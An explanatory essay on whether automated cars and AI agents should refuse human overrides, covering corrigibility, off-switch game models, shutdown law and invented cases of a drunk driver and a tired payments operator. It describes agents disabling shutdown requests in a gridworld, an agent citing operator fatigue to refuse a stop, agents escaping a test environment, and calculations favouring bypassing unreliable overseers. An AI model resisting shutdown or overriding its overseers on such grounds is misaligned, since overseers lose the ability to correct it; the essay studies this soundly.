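# When an AI system should refuse a human attempt to override it

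## What counts as overriding a machine, and what a machine can check first

An override is any human act meant to stop or change what an automated system is doing. Most machines that run without constant human control give people some way to do this, such as a brake pedal, a red button or a typed command. Engineers usually treat the override as the last safeguard when the automation goes wrong, which assumes that the person intervening can assess the situation at least as well as the machine can. This is often true, but people also reach for the controls when they are drunk, barely awake, confused or under threat from somebody else. A designer therefore has to decide beforehand whether the machine should obey at once, check the person or refuse.

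Two invented cases show the difficulty. In the first, a very drunk man is riding home in his own automated car. The car is in its lane on a motorway at 100 km/h, with nothing wrong. He decides that it has missed his exit and grabs the wheel.

An operator at a small firm has been awake for most of two days. A software agent, an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks on a computer, has sent 200 of a batch of 400 supplier payments for her. She orders it to stop. A minute later, she orders it to send the remaining payments to a new account whose number she has just received by email.

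All three acts are overrides in the broad sense. Car regulators use the word more narrowly. In the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping, it means a driver's input that takes priority over the system's steering or speed control while the system stays on. The usage is unsettled even there, since a British proposal from May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would replace "override" with "deactivate" in the regulation's introduction.

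### Stopping, taking over and giving new orders

Stopping a machine, taking it over and changing its instructions make very different demands on the person. A stop only ends the system's activity or brings it to rest somewhere safe. After a takeover, the human steers the process. After a changed instruction, the machine keeps working, but towards a different goal.

Stopping a machine requires almost no skill from the person who orders it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, covers cars that have no controls for a driver. A passenger in such a car might pull an emergency lever, which a drunk person can do about as well as anyone. The driving system would then pull over if there is a shoulder, or otherwise stop in its path. The passenger decides that the car will stop, while the software determines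 how and does the braking.

Taking the wheel is different. At 100 km/h the car travels about 28 metres every second, and once it hands over control, only the man's eyesight and reactions keep it in its lane.

When an operator changes a machine's instructions, the machine keeps its skill, which can make things worse. The agent will send 200 payments to a fraudster as quickly and accurately as it would have sent them to the suppliers, so the operator's judgement has to be sound. Many changed instructions are harmless, though. If the man had asked the car to take him to his sister's house, nobody would want it to refuse. SAE International's definition of the driving task excludes the choice of destination, which it leaves to the user. Fitness depends on the task, so the man can be fit to choose an address even though he is unfit to steer.

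Some real commands fit more than one category. A driver who stamps on the brake pedal wants to stop, but he also does the braking himself, with traffic behind him, so the act is partly a takeover.

### Four checks, and how they come apart

Before it yields, a system can check whether the input was deliberate. A knee can knock a steering wheel and a sleeping driver can slump onto it, so designers require a certain force, a minimum duration or a double press. The system can also check whether the person is authorised, using keys, passwords or job roles. It can run a fitness check, which tests whether the person is sober, awake, attentive and competent enough to do the task at that moment. It can also check whether carrying out the command would cause immediate harm, for example because a van is alongside or the bank has flagged the account.

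All three acts in the two cases pass the first two checks, subject to one condition about the new account, but they differ on fitness and harm.

| Check | Drunk owner grabs the wheel | Tired operator says stop | Tired operator redirects the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate input | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Authorised person | Passes: it is his car | Passes | Passes, unless the firm wants a second signature for a new payee |
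| Fit person | Fails | Passes: she only has to say stop | Doubtful |
| No immediate harm | Depends on the traffic beside him | Passes: some suppliers wait | Fails if the email was a fraud, which the agent may have no means of knowing |

People confuse authorisation with fitness more often than any other pair. SAE International's levels of driving automation, which run from 0 to 5, show the difference. A Level 3 system does all the driving but relies on a person to take over when prompted, while Level 4 and 5 systems can bring the car to a safe stop without human help. SAE calls the person on call in a Level 3 car the "fallback-ready user". Someone who wrongly falls asleep keeps that role, even though they can no longer take over.

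A person can also be fit to take control without having the right to. A sober hitchhiker with a driving licence is fit to drive the car but has no right to drive it. A thief with the operator's password may be wide awake and pass the fitness check more easily than the operator would. The check also does little to detect coercion, since a person under threat can be sober, rested and attentive.

The harm check can prevent some of what a fitness check is meant to prevent, without judging the person. A car that detects a van alongside can resist a swerve into it whether the driver is drunk or sober. But a drunk driver who steers smoothly into an empty lane passes the harm check, and is then in control of the car at motorway speed.

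Any fitness check will sometimes deny an override to a person who is fit (a false refusal) and sometimes grant one to a person who is unfit (a false handover). False refusals are a concern because the person may have noticed a problem that the machine has not. SAE International expects a Level 3 car to give up the driving when the user asks for this reason, since the user may have noticed a failure that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A false refusal would leave a sober driver who feels the car pulling to one side unable to steer it.

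Both terms describe the person's state, not the outcome. The drunk man might be right, for example if the car's sensors have missed a lorry coming the wrong way. Refusing him could then kill him, but it still would not be a false refusal.

### Three places to put a lock

An interlock is a device that blocks an action until a set condition holds. A lockout is a state in which a machine denies a person a function, for a time or until a reset. Which action is blocked matters more than the mechanism that blocks it.

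Some locks prevent a machine from starting, such as the ignition interlock, which keeps a car's engine off until the driver gives a clean breath sample. Its great advantage is that the car is still parked, so a refusal leaves everything as it was.

Other locks keep a person from using the automation. A car may keep its self-driving feature off after the driver has ignored its warnings. This makes sense as a deterrent, but it is an odd response to a driver who is unfit and intends to keep going, because that person must then drive without the feature.

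Only a lock against taking over blocks an override, so it alone bears directly on whether a machine may refuse one. It acts on a process already under way, with no neutral outcome to fall back on, because either the machine keeps steering or the person starts. By analogy, we can still learn from the other locks how well a sensor detects drunkenness and how people behave when a machine refuses them, but not what happens when a machine keeps control of a vehicle at speed.

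A milder version of the takeover lock is a delay, which SAE International allows for at Levels 4 and 5. A car in a tight curve may release the wheel gradually, as the user shows by steering that he is back in the task. A car in a high-speed convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy first, since human drivers may not be able to hold such gaps safely. The convoy delay would apply even to a sober expert. The SAE document describes these as possible designs and imposes no requirements.

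A takeover lock might also change the man's legal position. In *Human Masters/Robot Servants*, Widen and Wolf (2025) warn that merely being able to control a highly automated vehicle can make an occupant liable without any fault. They want manufacturers who intend their vehicles to carry drunk owners home to consider the legal outcome when designing them. A wheel that he cannot engage is one obvious design option, although they also think the industry needs changes to federal law. In a Level 3 car, his drunkenness is a problem even before he touches the controls, because the user may read a book or watch a video but must remain able to take control on request, as William Widen and Philip Koopman point out in JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law*. According to the California Senate Public Safety Committee's analysis of *AB 2502*, the bill would go further and count deliberately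 moving a car at Levels 0 to 3 as driving for the purposes of drunk-driving crimes.

### Somewhere safe to stop

A safe state is one in which the system can stay with little danger while neither a human nor a machine controls it. For a car, the nearest technical term is "minimal risk condition", which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

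A stopped vehicle is not necessarily safe. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes a hierarchy of places that might count as safe depending on the circumstances, including an active traffic lane, a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot and the front of a hospital emergency department. IBTimes UK's *Drunk Woman Driving Home Via Tesla Autopilot Apprehended, Charged With DUI* reports a case at the bottom of that range, in which a car came to rest in the middle of a Florida highway.

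Halting the payments between two transfers leaves them close to a safe state. Two hundred suppliers have their money, the rest are waiting, and somebody has to keep a record so that nobody is paid twice. Halting during a transfer, after the money has left one account and before it has reached the other, would be worse, so a sensible agent would finish or reverse that transfer before stopping.

### Corrigibility

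In AI safety, corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out four minimum requirements in *Corrigibility* (2015). The system must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least report the fault. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

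Later definitions of corrigibility keep the same core idea but differ in scope. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, then develop a variant for shutdown. Nayebi (2026) describes the aim as a system that stays open to correction, shutdown or modification if it goes wrong.

The four requirements in Soares and colleagues set no conditions on the programmers' state. But the requirements refer to programmers, and the drunk man is not his car's programmer. A car that refuses to give him the wheel could still be perfectly corrigible towards the company that built it. The operator's case is harder because she may well be the person responsible for the agent.

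### Where the positions part

There are three main answers to what a machine should do when someone unfit tries to override it.

1. Humans must always be able to override, whatever state they are in.
2. The machine should weigh the human's judgement against its own, and yield when the human is more likely to be right.
3. Control should pass only to a fit person, while stopping stays open to anyone.

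Under the first answer, the man gets to steer the car. Under the second, he probably doesn't. The operator can probably stop the agent, but only because it judges that stopping would do little harm or that she may be right, and a machine that was confident enough could continue. Under the third, the man can't steer but can make the car pull over, and the agent stops as soon as the operator tells it to. Changed instructions are harder to classify under this third answer. Redirecting the money looks like a takeover because money is hard to recover once sent, while giving the car a new destination doesn't look like one.

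Much of the disagreement is about facts, including whether human overrides usually help and how accurately a machine can check the person attempting one. The case for checking is strong if overrides usually make things worse, but even a decent check may do more harm than good if they usually help. The check's accuracy depends on the sensor, on how closely what it measures tracks the person's ability, and on what share of the people attempting an override are unfit.

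The third answer also depends heavily on the machine having a safe state. A man refused the wheel can still end the ride if the car can pull over, but he has no such option in a machine that cannot stop safely. American rules on automated vehicles have already accepted the ability to stop safely in place of a driver who can take over. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes one set of conditions that requires a manual override at any time and a driver ready in the seat, and another that allows the vehicle to have no driver on board if it can reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

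Who judges the operator's fitness also matters. A breath sensor that blocks a car applies a fixed limit that people chose in advance and can change. An AI agent that concludes from the operator's typing that she is too tired to be obeyed is making the judgement itself, about a person who is trying to switch it off. Soares and colleagues argue that a capable system with mistaken goals would by default have an incentive to resist correction, which would give it a reason to judge her unfit.

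## The case that humans must always be able to override

The case for an unconditional right to override rests on doubts about the machine and doesn't require the person to be a good judge. Soares and colleagues define a corrigible system as one that goes along with whatever its creators "regard as" a correction, which includes cases where the creators may be wrong about what needs correcting. A system that accepted only the corrections it agreed with would not meet this definition.

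People who hold this view can agree that a drunk man drives worse than his automated car, and that an operator who has been awake for two days may be wrong to halt a batch of supplier payments. They accept bad overrides because they want to avoid a machine that decides which humans it has to obey.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, defend a nearly absolute version of this view. They propose AI models whose only goal is to help a designated person guide, correct and control them. In their training examples, an agent fails at corrigibility if it refuses the person's order for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, or if it is told to throw away all the food in a pantry and donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead. They rely on outside safeguards to prevent harmful orders. These include technical limits that apply whatever the person commands.

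Others defend only the human ability to stop an AI system. Perez (2026) does so in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines. Most of the arguments below are also strongest for stopping a system, and weaker when the person wants to direct what it does.

### The machine may have the wrong goal

An AI system can pursue the wrong goal with no internal sign that the goal is wrong. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) gives three reasons why developers may need to change a system's goal. They may have specified it badly, as when training a chatbot on user approval makes it flatter people. The system may have learned a well-specified goal incorrectly. Or the developers may later want something different.

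Suppose the firm told its payments agent to clear all 400 payments by midnight, and forgot to say that disputed invoices should wait. The operator remembers this halfway through and orders a stop. Stopping at 200 fails the goal the agent was given, and checking the order against that goal won't reveal the omission, which only the operator knows about.

A mistaken goal can also give the system a reason to avoid correction. Hudson illustrates this with a gridworld, a simple simulated board on which an agent moves from tile to tile. The agent must reach a target, and on the way it crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the board disables these requests.

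With no further incentive, the agent's best strategy is to walk straight to the target and ignore any request to shut down. If the designers penalise ignoring requests, its best strategy is to detour and first press the button that prevents them. If they reward shutting down instead, its best strategy is to keep looping back over the tile until it triggers a request. In this small world the designers could also penalise pressing the button, but in a realistic setting they could not list every way of preventing a request.

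### A stop works without a diagnosis

Perez describes a stop as a fail-safe, a mechanism that operates when ordinary safeguards have failed. Its advantage is that a person can use it without knowing what went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

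Victorian railways built the same idea into their rules. Train crews clipped small explosive charges to the rail to warn the driver of a following train. According to Perez, a driver who ran over one had to stop, with no discretion. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a driver who received no further signal after the explosion also had to treat that as a danger signal. The rule would have lost much of its value if drivers had first questioned whether the guard who laid the charge was fit for duty.

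There is less agreement about how much stopping a machine depends on its cooperation. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), warns that people may find a highly advanced system difficult to shut down unless it cooperates. Perez would rather not depend on cooperation at all. An AI model only produces output, and ordinary software turns that output into action, so someone can revoke a password or cut a connection whatever the model produces. The bank could cancel the payments agent's access, for example.

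External controls have gaps too. Perez identifies six places where people might halt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and different firms often control them. Halting the model does not recall instructions it has already sent. A defender of the unconditional rule has good reason to want both a system that does not resist and a switch that works if the system does resist.

### The machine would interpret any exception

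Suppose the payments agent must obey a stop unless the operator is unfit. The agent has to apply this rule at the moment of the stop, when it has plenty of evidence that she is unfit. She has been awake for most of two days, her messages are full of typing errors, and she has changed her mind twice. If the agent's goal favours finishing the batch, it can use this real evidence to justify refusing her.

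Supporters of the unconditional rule worry about a narrow, sensible-looking exception because it would apply most easily to tired and frightened people, who are common in emergencies. Perez adds that an AI system may be able to corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it. He concludes that the system should have no power to judge whether a valid command binds it or to disable the mechanism that enforces the command.

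The word "valid" allows some checks. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez therefore wants a system outside the agent to verify who issued a command and whether that person had the authority to do so. An unconditional duty to obey the operator is compatible with checking that a command came from the operator.

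For physical equipment, by contrast, Perez wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use without a password. In one of his scenarios, an AI-controlled oven overheats while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. Almost any test of competence would exclude the child, the only person able to prevent a fire.

Perez's objection about interpretation would be much weaker against a breath sensor that controlled access to a car's steering wheel. The sensor could still be wrong, but it has a fixed limit and no payments to finish, and its designers can test it separately from the system it guards.

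### A needless stop is usually cheap

Stopping a machine for no good reason often does little harm compared with failing to stop a dangerous one. Perez reports that the British train operator Greater Anglia recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused over 4,100 minutes of delay, or roughly 19 minutes per misuse. British railways punish this nuisance with fines, but they have kept the alarms.

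Escalators show what can happen when designers worry too much about misuse. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them, which could make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. The transit authority there then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody used the stop button within about two minutes, though a single comparison can't show that the campaign caused the faster response.

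A rough calculation shows how strongly such costs favour obedience. Suppose a needless halt costs the firm £500 in late fees, while ignoring a justified order to halt costs it £50,000. If *p* is the probability that the operator is right to stop the payments, obeying has an expected cost of £500 × (1 − *p*) and refusing has an expected cost of £50,000 × *p*. Obeying is cheaper whenever *p* exceeds about 1%, so the system should usually obey even a very unreliable operator.

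But this is still a threshold, and the machine would have to estimate *p*. On its own, this argument supports a machine that weighs the human's judgement and nearly always gives in. To justify an unconditional rule, the defender also needs to argue that a machine with a mistaken goal should not be trusted to estimate *p*.

The cost argument also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true. Perez notes that abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release the operators were trying to prevent. On British trains, if a passenger pulls the alarm between stations, the driver now decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A supporter of human control can accept this compromise more easily than an automated decision, because a human still decides.

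The argument also doesn't justify letting the drunk man take the wheel. Giving it to him at 100 km/h could kill people within seconds, so allowing a needless takeover may do as much harm as refusing a necessary one. Anyone who defends his right to steer has to argue instead that letting machines interpret exceptions is dangerous.

### Ranking deference above the task

It is hard to specify a system that always defers to humans. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced work by Soares and colleagues, acknowledged that no proposal yet met all the requirements and called the problem wide open. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a design that meets them within a mathematical model, under stated conditions.

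The model is a version of the off-switch game, in which an AI assistant decides whether to leave a human the chance to switch it off. The assistant and the human each see part of the situation. The assistant can act at once (which disables the switch), switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to reply "on" or "off".

Nayebi gives the assistant five separate scores instead of a single reward. The assistant adds them up using weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. The weights in this table are examples that satisfy his conditions for a task whose value lies between −10 and +10.

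| Objective | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting unasked or switching itself off | 43 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch remains as likely to work as before, falling to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 if the action keeps future options open, −1 otherwise | 21 |
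| Task | −10 to +10 | 1 |

In the worst case for waiting, the assistant gains 43 for deference but loses 22 for lying, 21 for a high-impact action and 10 on the task, for a total of −10. In the best case for acting without permission, it loses 43 but gains 22 for honesty and 10 on the task, for a total of −11. Waiting still scores higher, so the best policy always waits. Similar comparisons show that it also tells the truth and avoids needless impact. The task affects only the choices left open after deference, honesty and impact are settled.

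In this calculation, the assistant's willingness to wait does not depend on the human's competence. Nayebi points out that the result holds for imperfectly rational humans and for any division of information between the two sides. In simpler versions of the game, the assistant defers because the human probably knows something useful, so it can become less willing to wait when the human seems unreliable.

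The guarantee has limits. A real system would have to learn the five scores from data, and Nayebi shows that the bound on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the errors in learning and planning. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. He also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent altered by an attacker will ever break the rules, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. In practice, an assistant that waits for approval before every action is also slow, and people who approve hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them.

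### When the person at the switch is unfit

A perfectly deferential assistant can still do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent, so a system can have either without the other. In his example of a corrigible system that does harm, the proposed action is worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the overseer always says "on". The assistant waits, tells the truth and obeys, and the result is −2. In the opposite example, the assistant disables its off switch and does something mildly useful, which benefits people but violates corrigibility.

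To guarantee a benefit as well, Nayebi needs two more assumptions, both from Carey and Everitt. "Vigilance" means that the human always says "off" when the proposed action has a lower expected value than shutdown, given what they have seen and been told. "Caution" means that shutting down does no harm on average. If both hold, the task's expected value for the human is at least zero.

An unfit overseer can easily violate the vigilance assumption. One who has fallen asleep, or who approves everything because she is exhausted, fits Nayebi's counterexample. The assistant still obeys her, but it is no longer guaranteed to do some good.

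However, the assumption requires the human to stop bad actions but doesn't forbid her to stop good ones. Whenever a vigilant human says "on", the action is at least as good as shutdown, and whenever she says "off", the machine shuts down. So the outcome can't be worse than leaving the machine off throughout, which has a value of at least zero under the caution assumption. This guarantee fails if a confused overseer presses the button too rarely, but it still holds if she presses it too often, although the machine is then less useful.

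In the payments example, if the tired operator stops the agent for no reason, some suppliers wait to be paid. But if she approves the agent's proposal to send 200 payments to the account from the email, the firm may lose the money even though the agent is fully corrigible. Truthfulness would help only if the agent had evidence of the fraud. Nayebi's model doesn't cover the drunk man's grab for the wheel, because the human in it can only say "on" or "off" and can't take over the task.

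Supporters of deference tend to rely on safeguards outside the AI system to deal with unfit overseers. Potham and Harms propose certifying the people in charge for technical competence, ethical grounding and the ability to make decisions. Certification could keep an incompetent person out of the job, but it can't show whether a certified person is awake on a particular night months later, so employers would still need shift limits or a second person on duty.

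Perez suggests another protection that doesn't involve judging the person. For some actions, the law could require a delay before an instruction takes irreversible effect, for example by holding a bank transfer before it settles. The agent would obey the tired operator and queue the payments to the new account, and she or a colleague could cancel them in the morning. Such delays would work well for money and deleted files, but not for steering a vehicle, where instructions must take effect immediately.

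### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making the right to stop a machine part of general AI law. Article 14 covers systems the Act classifies as high-risk, including some used in hiring and lending. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. A recital, which explains the Act's purpose, says the overseer should be able to decide whether, when and how to intervene, and calls for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

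This resembles the unconditional position, since under Article 14 the override does not depend on whether the system judges the overseer's decision to be a good one. But Perez finds large gaps in the rules on using the stop button. The supplier must build the button in, and the organisation using the system must assign people to oversee the system. The Act does not specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or when the system may restart. No public authority has the power to press the button. A separate provision requires organisations to stop using a high-risk system temporarily if they have reason to think it presents certain risks, but they make that assessment themselves.

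Most other rules require less. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of these, in the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. The others mostly suspend a service or its use. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident.

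The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies mainly cover decisions made before release. According to Perez, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some situations, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halting further development at a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding a model if its remaining risk is unacceptable. None of the three sets out how to halt a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard comes closer, since it calls for developers to make sure overseers understand when and how to interrupt a system, but it does not require developers to build a way to do so. These frameworks regulate the companies' own conduct rather than how a model should respond when someone orders it to stop.

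Perez's legal argument is that a right to stop a system is worth little if the person who notices the danger lacks the authority to act, or if the person with the authority lacks a working switch. He reviewed 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm, which two AI models had coded, and found that in about 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but absent, cases involving physical harm or autonomous agents usually lacked the technical means, while cases involving harms such as fraud and biased risk scores mostly lacked the legal authority. This evidence suggests that failing to stop a system is a much more common problem than stopping one needlessly, although a database of harmful incidents will contain few needless stops.

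### Should the duty depend on the circumstances?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, wants agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, don't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He asks for this rather than unconditional obedience because different responses to a shutdown request may be desirable in different situations.

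He then specifies extreme circumstances, in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe such as human extinction. He chooses these because his paper examines the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival because people could not shut down a malfunctioning system. He doesn't argue that agents should refuse other requests, so he gives no verdict on the drunk passenger or the tired operator, since neither is trying to prevent such a catastrophe.

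Thorstad challenges the reasons for an unconditional rule. Supporters often argue that a system will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals. He adds that a request to stop gives the agent new information, because it suggests that a human has seen something wrong. He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to.

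Thorstad also objects that making agents safer can make them perform worse. He examines a method that trains agents to have no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so that they have no reason to resist shutdown. In one of his examples, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two steps to five. The trained agent chooses randomly between the two lengths, even if the longer game offers far more coins. If the short game were worth 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that picked each half the time would average about 50. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax, and doubts that it is justified unless the danger is better established.

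A defender of the unconditional rule can reply that somebody has to recognise the specified circumstances when the request arrives. If the agent does this, a conditional rule is least reliable when it matters most, because an agent that is about to cause a disaster through a mistaken goal may well predict that everything will be fine. Thorstad's answer, that the request itself should make the agent reconsider, works for an agent that takes human alarm seriously. But such an agent could reasonably take the alarm less seriously if the human were drunk, even though he might still be right.

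The defender can add that, because nobody can rehearse an existential catastrophe, the system and its operators can practice only on ordinary stops, including foolish ones. Thorstad himself is sympathetic to giving AI systems ample experience of shutdown requests during training, but he denies that needing this training proves they would otherwise resist shutdown in a catastrophe.

The best reply to the objection that obedience causes losses is that they come from one method of training, not from obedience itself. Hudson's method first lets the agent refuse any correction without penalty, so it has no reason to detour to the button that disables requests. The method then scores each action as though the agent had refused all corrections, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. The routes' scores keep their order, so the agent chooses the same route as before, but it now does slightly better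 by accepting a shutdown request than by refusing it. The agent accepts only corrections that arrive through channels its designers have designated, so the designers would still have to decide whether to include a passenger's grab at the wheel.

Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, this change does not reduce performance, and reports that it worked in gridworlds and, as an instruction in the prompt, with language models. These tests are modest, and the proof compares performance only up to the first signal to change or stop, so it excludes whatever the firm loses after a needless stop. No training method can remove that loss if the agent is to obey.

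## The case that the machine should weigh the human's judgement

A machine that always obeys will make mistakes it could have avoided. Some researchers therefore want it to compare the person's judgement with its own, and to follow an order only when obeying is likely to serve the person better than refusing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has helped develop the theory behind this position. His paper *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* starts from three principles: the machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it is uncertain at first what those values are, and it can learn about them by observing people's choices. None of these requires the machine to obey, so any willingness to be switched off has to follow from its uncertainty about what people want.

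### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell co-wrote, works this out in a model with one human, one robot and one decision. The robot is considering an action that has a value *U* to the human, positive if it helps her and negative if it harms her. She knows *U* but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each value *U* might take. The robot's objective is to get her as much value as possible. It moves first and has the same three options as the assistant in Nayebi's later version of the game. If it acts at once, she receives *U*, and if it switches itself off, she receives 0. If it announces the action and waits, she receives *U* by allowing it or 0 by pressing the off switch.

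For the payments agent, the action would be sending the remaining 200 payments, and waiting would mean asking the operator before it does so.

The robot has to compare waiting with the best it could do without her. On its own, it would act if the average of its guesses, written E[*U*], were positive, and switch itself off otherwise. That is worth max(E[*U*], 0). If it waits, it delivers *U* only when she allows the action. Let π(*U*) be the chance that she allows an action of value *U*. The robot's incentive to defer is then:

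Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

A rational human allows every action that helps her and blocks every action that harms her, so waiting for her secures all the gains and avoids all the losses. Acting alone brings the losses along with the gains, and switching off brings neither, so Δ, the expected advantage of waiting over the better of these alternatives, is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her, even if the robot is 99.9% sure that the action is good, because she would block it in the remaining 0.1% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

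The result requires the human's choice to depend on *U*. If lightning sometimes trips the switch, whatever the robot is about to do, waiting gives a random mixture of acting and switching off, which can't beat the better of the two. In this model, the same is true of waiting for a man so drunk that his choices bear no relation to the danger.

### When the human makes mistakes

Most people's judgement falls somewhere between perfect and random. Russell acknowledged in Scientific American that machines which learn human values will have to cope with people who are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

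Suppose sending the rest of the batch is worth +10 with probability 0.9, and −20 with probability 0.1 because some invoices may be in dispute. If the agent acts alone, the average value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits for an operator who never makes mistakes, the average value is 9, because she lets the good batches through and blocks the bad ones. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9(1 − *e*) − 2*e*, or 9 − 11*e*, which exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, about 18%. So the agent should defer to an operator who is right more than nine times in eleven, and otherwise go ahead without her.

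In the game, the robot decides whether to wait for the human before she has said anything, whereas a real override arrives as a command. The threshold error rate is the same in both cases. Suppose 10% of batches are bad, and the operator errs 10% of the time and says stop. She would correctly stop a bad batch in 9% of all cases and wrongly stop a good one in another 9%, so her command raises the probability of a bad batch from 10% to 50%. With these stakes, the agent should stop whenever that probability is above one third. If her error rate rises to about 18%, her command raises the probability only to one third, and beyond that error rate the agent has reason to carry on.

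Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the operator allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. With β at 5, she would block the good batch about 12% of the time and allow the bad one less than 2% of the time, and waiting would be worth 7.9. With β at 10, she would block the good batch about 27% of the time and allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth only 6.3, so the agent would do better to act without waiting.

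If the robot's guesses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive takes a form that separates the two considerations:

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

π′(*U*) is how sharply the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term after the minus sign is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random. The term before it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly her decisions depend on how good the action is. Her fitness to decide affects this term, because being drunk or exhausted presumably weakens that dependence.

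The normal distribution and this error curve are convenient assumptions that may not fit a real case. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes both. Its version needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, how often the human decides correctly when the action is good, and how often when it isn't.

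If the operator blocks a good batch with probability *a* and allows a bad one with probability *b*, waiting is worth 9 − 9*a* − 2*b*. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 7, the same as acting alone, so the agent loses nothing by asking her. If she stops everything, waiting is worth 0. The agent therefore has the strongest reason to bypass an operator who stops it too readily. Defenders of an unconditional right to stop think the right is worth keeping despite the needless stops.

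### A toddler and an off switch

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a responsible car would not give the child "a big red off switch". The car has little doubt that it should drive safely to the school. If its driving did go wrong, the toddler would struggle to understand the problem, let alone respond sensibly. The argument rests on the child's limited reasoning, and they add that it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

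Hiding the switch from a child is milder than ignoring the child's press, since the designer could simply put the control out of reach. What the control does also matters. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example of a car that should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident, but should certainly defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow. Hardly anyone would want to give a small child the power to take over the driving, but the red switch only stops the car.

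If pressing the button made the car pull over somewhere safe and call a parent, obeying the toddler would do little harm. A car that maximises expected value would still refuse, because a press unrelated to any danger gives it no information, and even a small expected loss is a reason to keep driving. People who want anyone to be able to stop the car would accept that loss to protect against a fault the car can't detect.

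However, a child's press can sometimes be informative. In the overheating oven scenario, the child in the kitchen knows nothing about ovens but is much more likely to press the button when there is smoke, so the calculation could favour obeying. Whether it does depends on how reliably the person's alarm corresponds to the danger in front of them, and general competence is only a rough guide to that.

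### Learning from imperfect orders

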